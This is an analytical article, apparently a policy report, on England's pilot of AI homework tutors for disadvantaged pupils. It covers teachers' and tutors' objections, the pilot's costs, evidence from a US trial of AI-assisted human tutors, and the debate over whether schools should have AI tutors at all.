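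The pilot is unlikely to show whether pupils with special educational needs learn more with the tools. Nearly a fifth of pupils in England have an identified need, so a pioneer with 500 pupils might have about 100, with needs ranging from dyslexia to hearing loss. That is enough pupils to discover that a screen reader does not work with the tool, but too few with any one need to measure the tool's effect on them.

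### What teachers would have to do

In a National Education Union (NEU) survey that Kenney reported in April, 14% of members in English state schools supported AI tutoring and 49% opposed it. Another 36% had no opinion, understandably, since the tools did not exist yet. Of the teachers surveyed, 76% used AI for their work, up from 53% a year earlier. They used it mainly to make resources, plan lessons and do paperwork, none of which involves pupils talking to a chatbot.

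Opponents feared that AI would undermine teachers' relationships with pupils. Sarah Hannafin of the school leaders' union NAHT said AI tools should "never replace face-to-face interaction", according to The Independent's *Schools in Britain set for major change*. Acland-Hood told MPs that the DfE did not expect "a bunch of robots" to replace education and that human connection "remains spectacularly important" (Kenney). This reassurance is convincing if pupils use the tutor only for homework, because it then mostly replaces a worksheet, a search engine or ChatGPT.

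It is less convincing for schools short of teachers. Monis-Weston worried that disadvantaged schools unable to recruit specialists might give pupils an AI tutor instead, which he thought could be "extremely impoverishing" for children with little support at home. A school with no physics teacher would be under pressure to do this, and the government has not published a rule that would stop it.

Some teachers in the survey saw AI tutoring as a way to avoid giving schools more money. The pilot is too small to support that charge. Its £2.4 million in contracts would buy 15 hours of tutoring each for 6,400 pupils, at the £25 an hour that Cohantimur found for online maths tutoring. Giving 300,000 pupils the same hours would cost about £112 million a year in one subject, so it is easy to see why ministers want something cheaper. But the teachers' suspicion is reasonable as a prediction, because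 the Treasury will find it easier to refuse money for human tutors if every school can have an AI one.

Ministers also say the tools will help teachers by showing them what pupils have not understood. But Selwyn described classrooms where pupils already use AI tutors and teachers do a lot of hidden work to keep the technology running and supply information about each child that the software lacks. He compared these teachers to the staff who hurry between a supermarket's self-service tills.

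Getting pupils to use a homework tutor would create work for teachers. If half of a teacher's 150 pupils don't log in one week, and she spends two minutes on each of them, talking to the pupil or writing to a parent, that takes two and a half hours. Schools could give the job to a teaching assistant or automate the reminders, but pupils who ignore the tutor could ignore automated reminders too.

Monis-Weston calculated that losing three minutes of every hour-long lesson to technical trouble would add up to half a year of lost teaching over a ten-year career. He suggested that schools compare each device with other uses of the same time and money, such as training teachers to give better feedback. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London who has researched AI in education for over 30 years, is more enthusiastic, but she told MPs that even the best tool would disappoint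 unless schools first took time to train the people using it.

Some school leaders already find AI useful in ways closer to their schools' own teaching. Katie Sharp of the Great Schools Trust told Kenney that its teachers had made AI avatars of themselves to give catch-up lessons to pupils who had missed school. Such lessons may address the recent widening of the attainment gap more directly than homework help, since the Education Policy Institute blames the widening on absence. Sharp also warned that without careful guidance pupils could become passive or dependent.

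### What human tutors want

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 individual tutors and 500 corporate members, asked the government in June to consult it before introducing the tools widely. Its president, John Nichols, called it "irresponsible to give AI tools to children with no oversight". Carl Morris, the vice-president, told Kenney that designing a tool with teachers was different from having an educator present when a child used it. The association was also uneasy that the scheme targeted disadvantaged pupils, and wanted a smaller test before the tools were used nationally.

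The pilot already meets part of this request, since it is small and the DfE said that teachers would supervise the first tests. The safety standards also require the tool to alert a school's safeguarding lead when a pupil may be at risk. But supervision in a pilot does not determine who will supervise a pupil working at home in 2028, and Morris's distinction between a teacher who helped design the tool and one who is present still applies.

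Tutors have a commercial interest here, because the government wants software to do what they are paid for. They also know things about one-to-one teaching that many classroom teachers don't, such as how to rebuild the confidence of a teenager who has decided she can't do maths. The association has had troubles since June, and five of its directors resigned publicly in September (Kenney, 2026, *Five board members resign from tutors’ membership group*).

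Helen Hayes, who chairs the education committee, asked in July whether an AI tutor could build rapport, or be a trusted adult for a child in care. Luckin replied that AI could help with this by supporting an adult who works with the child, and cited a small project in Manchester where teaching assistants use an AI tutor to help pupils. She said there was no evidence that interacting with AI all the time would be good for a child. Monis-Weston thought that pupils with a human tutor often try harder because they don't want to let the tutor down.

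Charities that work on tutoring also favour combining AI with human tutoring. Jen Fox of Action Tutoring welcomed the government's investment but said a fair education system needed evidence as well as tools. Susannah Hardyman, who used to run Action Tutoring and now leads the charity Impetus, told Chantler-Hicks that AI could extend "some of the key aspects of tutoring" to more pupils if human tutors and teachers kept them engaged and earned their trust. Becky Francis of the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) wanted schools to monitor AI tutors carefully and keep them closely aligned with lessons.

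An American trial supports giving AI to the tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports on a trial with more than 700 human tutors and 1,000 pupils from underserved communities. Some of the tutors had an AI assistant that suggested how an expert might respond, and their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a maths topic than the other tutors' pupils. Pupils of lower-rated tutors gained most, at 9 points. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor a year.

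This approach answers the tutors' concern about oversight, since a person decides what to say to the pupil. It could also make teaching assistants and volunteers better tutors. But it does not make human tutors' time cheaper, so it cannot reach 300,000 pupils without something like the National Tutoring Programme's budget. Acland-Hood mentioned promising results from both AI tutors and AI that supports human tutors, but the pilot is mainly funding tools that pupils use themselves. A sensible compromise would be to let most pupils practise with the AI tutor and spend the limited money for human tutors on those who don't log in or don't make progress with it.

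### Whether to have AI tutors at all

Ben Williamson's objection that the government's plan leaves no room for democratic debate applies to the earlier decision that schools should have AI tutors. The prototypes test whether developers can build an AI tutor, the pilots test how to improve it, and the standard specifies what a good one does, but none of these stages is designed to test that decision. If AI is a "social and public problem", as Williamson thinks it may be (Downes), improving the tutors cannot settle whether schools should have them.

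The standard that DSIT planned to share with other companies could also affect schools outside the pilot. Once suppliers have built products around it, the decision will be far harder to reverse than it is now.

Better trials would not fully meet the objection. *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (Leaton Gray, 2026) argues that producing better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. A trial showing how much an AI tutor raises science marks would not settle whether a poor child should have a person to talk to when a rich child does.

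The best answer to Williamson is that pupils are already using AI, without waiting for a debate. Roberts told MPs that 93% of UK pupils of GCSE or A-level age had used it for revision, schoolwork or homework. Luckin did not dispute this but said the data were contradictory, citing a survey of new university students in which only just over 60% had used AI at all. Even the lower figure is a majority. Crowley-Carbery and West therefore think the useful question is how effectively schools can harness AI, and no longer whether it will affect education. Without tools designed for schools, many pupils will keep using general chatbots. On this view, a public standard increases democratic control over what pupils use, because ministers, unlike OpenAI, answer to Parliament for it.

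Teenagers' use of chatbots at home is a good reason to regulate AI products and teach pupils how to use them, but a weaker reason for the state to supply a tutor. It could just as well lead a government to set less homework, or to pay for human tutors so that fewer pupils need a chatbot. Ministers have given teachers a part in designing the tools, which Bailey called "central" to the plans, but this does not give teachers a say in whether the tools should be built. Debating that question need not stop the research, since Parliament could discuss the pilot's results before the government commits to national use.

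Selwyn told MPs that Norway had announced a near ban on AI for children up to age 13, and that Los Angeles was limiting high school students to 90 minutes of screen time a day in school. He worried that a backlash could get rid of useful technology too. In September, Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter titled "Pause the rollout of AI-mediated tutoring in England".

The historian and educator Anthony Seldon and the investor Tim Bunting think the government is too slow. They argue that England is educating pupils for "an AI-less world that no longer exists", according to *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026). They want to move responsibility for AI in education temporarily from the DfE to a "rapid response unit" under an outside expert, and to have Ofsted downgrade schools with weak AI strategies. These changes would make it much harder for a school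 to turn down an AI tutor.

In February 2026, MPs on the education committee opened an inquiry into technology's role in education, with a remit that includes the risk of AI making inequalities between students worse (Education Business' *New inquiry on technology's role in education launched* (2026)). They have received many critical submissions. In one, the education researchers Fabio Tollon and Michał Wieczorek wrote that AI is held to a lower standard of proof than other changes to teaching, and that companies' claims and general enthusiasm were driving the spread of AI tutors (*Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)*). The pilot is partly a response to that problem, since it tests products before the government buys them for schools.

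The NEU told the committee that "funding shortfalls" and "unregulated and piecemeal change" made it hard for teachers to respond to AI with a clear educational purpose (*AI in schools and colleges*). At a hearing on 8 September, witnesses said that schools wanted "much clearer rules of the road" and called the DfE's guidance "quite laissez-faire" (Jordan, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*, 2026). The witnesses that day included an official of the teachers' union NASUWT and an executive from Pearson, one of the pioneers (House of Commons Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026).

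Two weeks later Hayes said that schools "urgently need" an AI framework (Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026)). The DfE's November proposals on safety standards also cover platforms for pupils with special needs, according to Tes, and could give headteachers more confidence that a product is safe. Headteachers would still have to decide whether pupils may refuse to use it, what to offer those with no laptop at home, and which member of staff has time to find out why a pupil stopped logging in.
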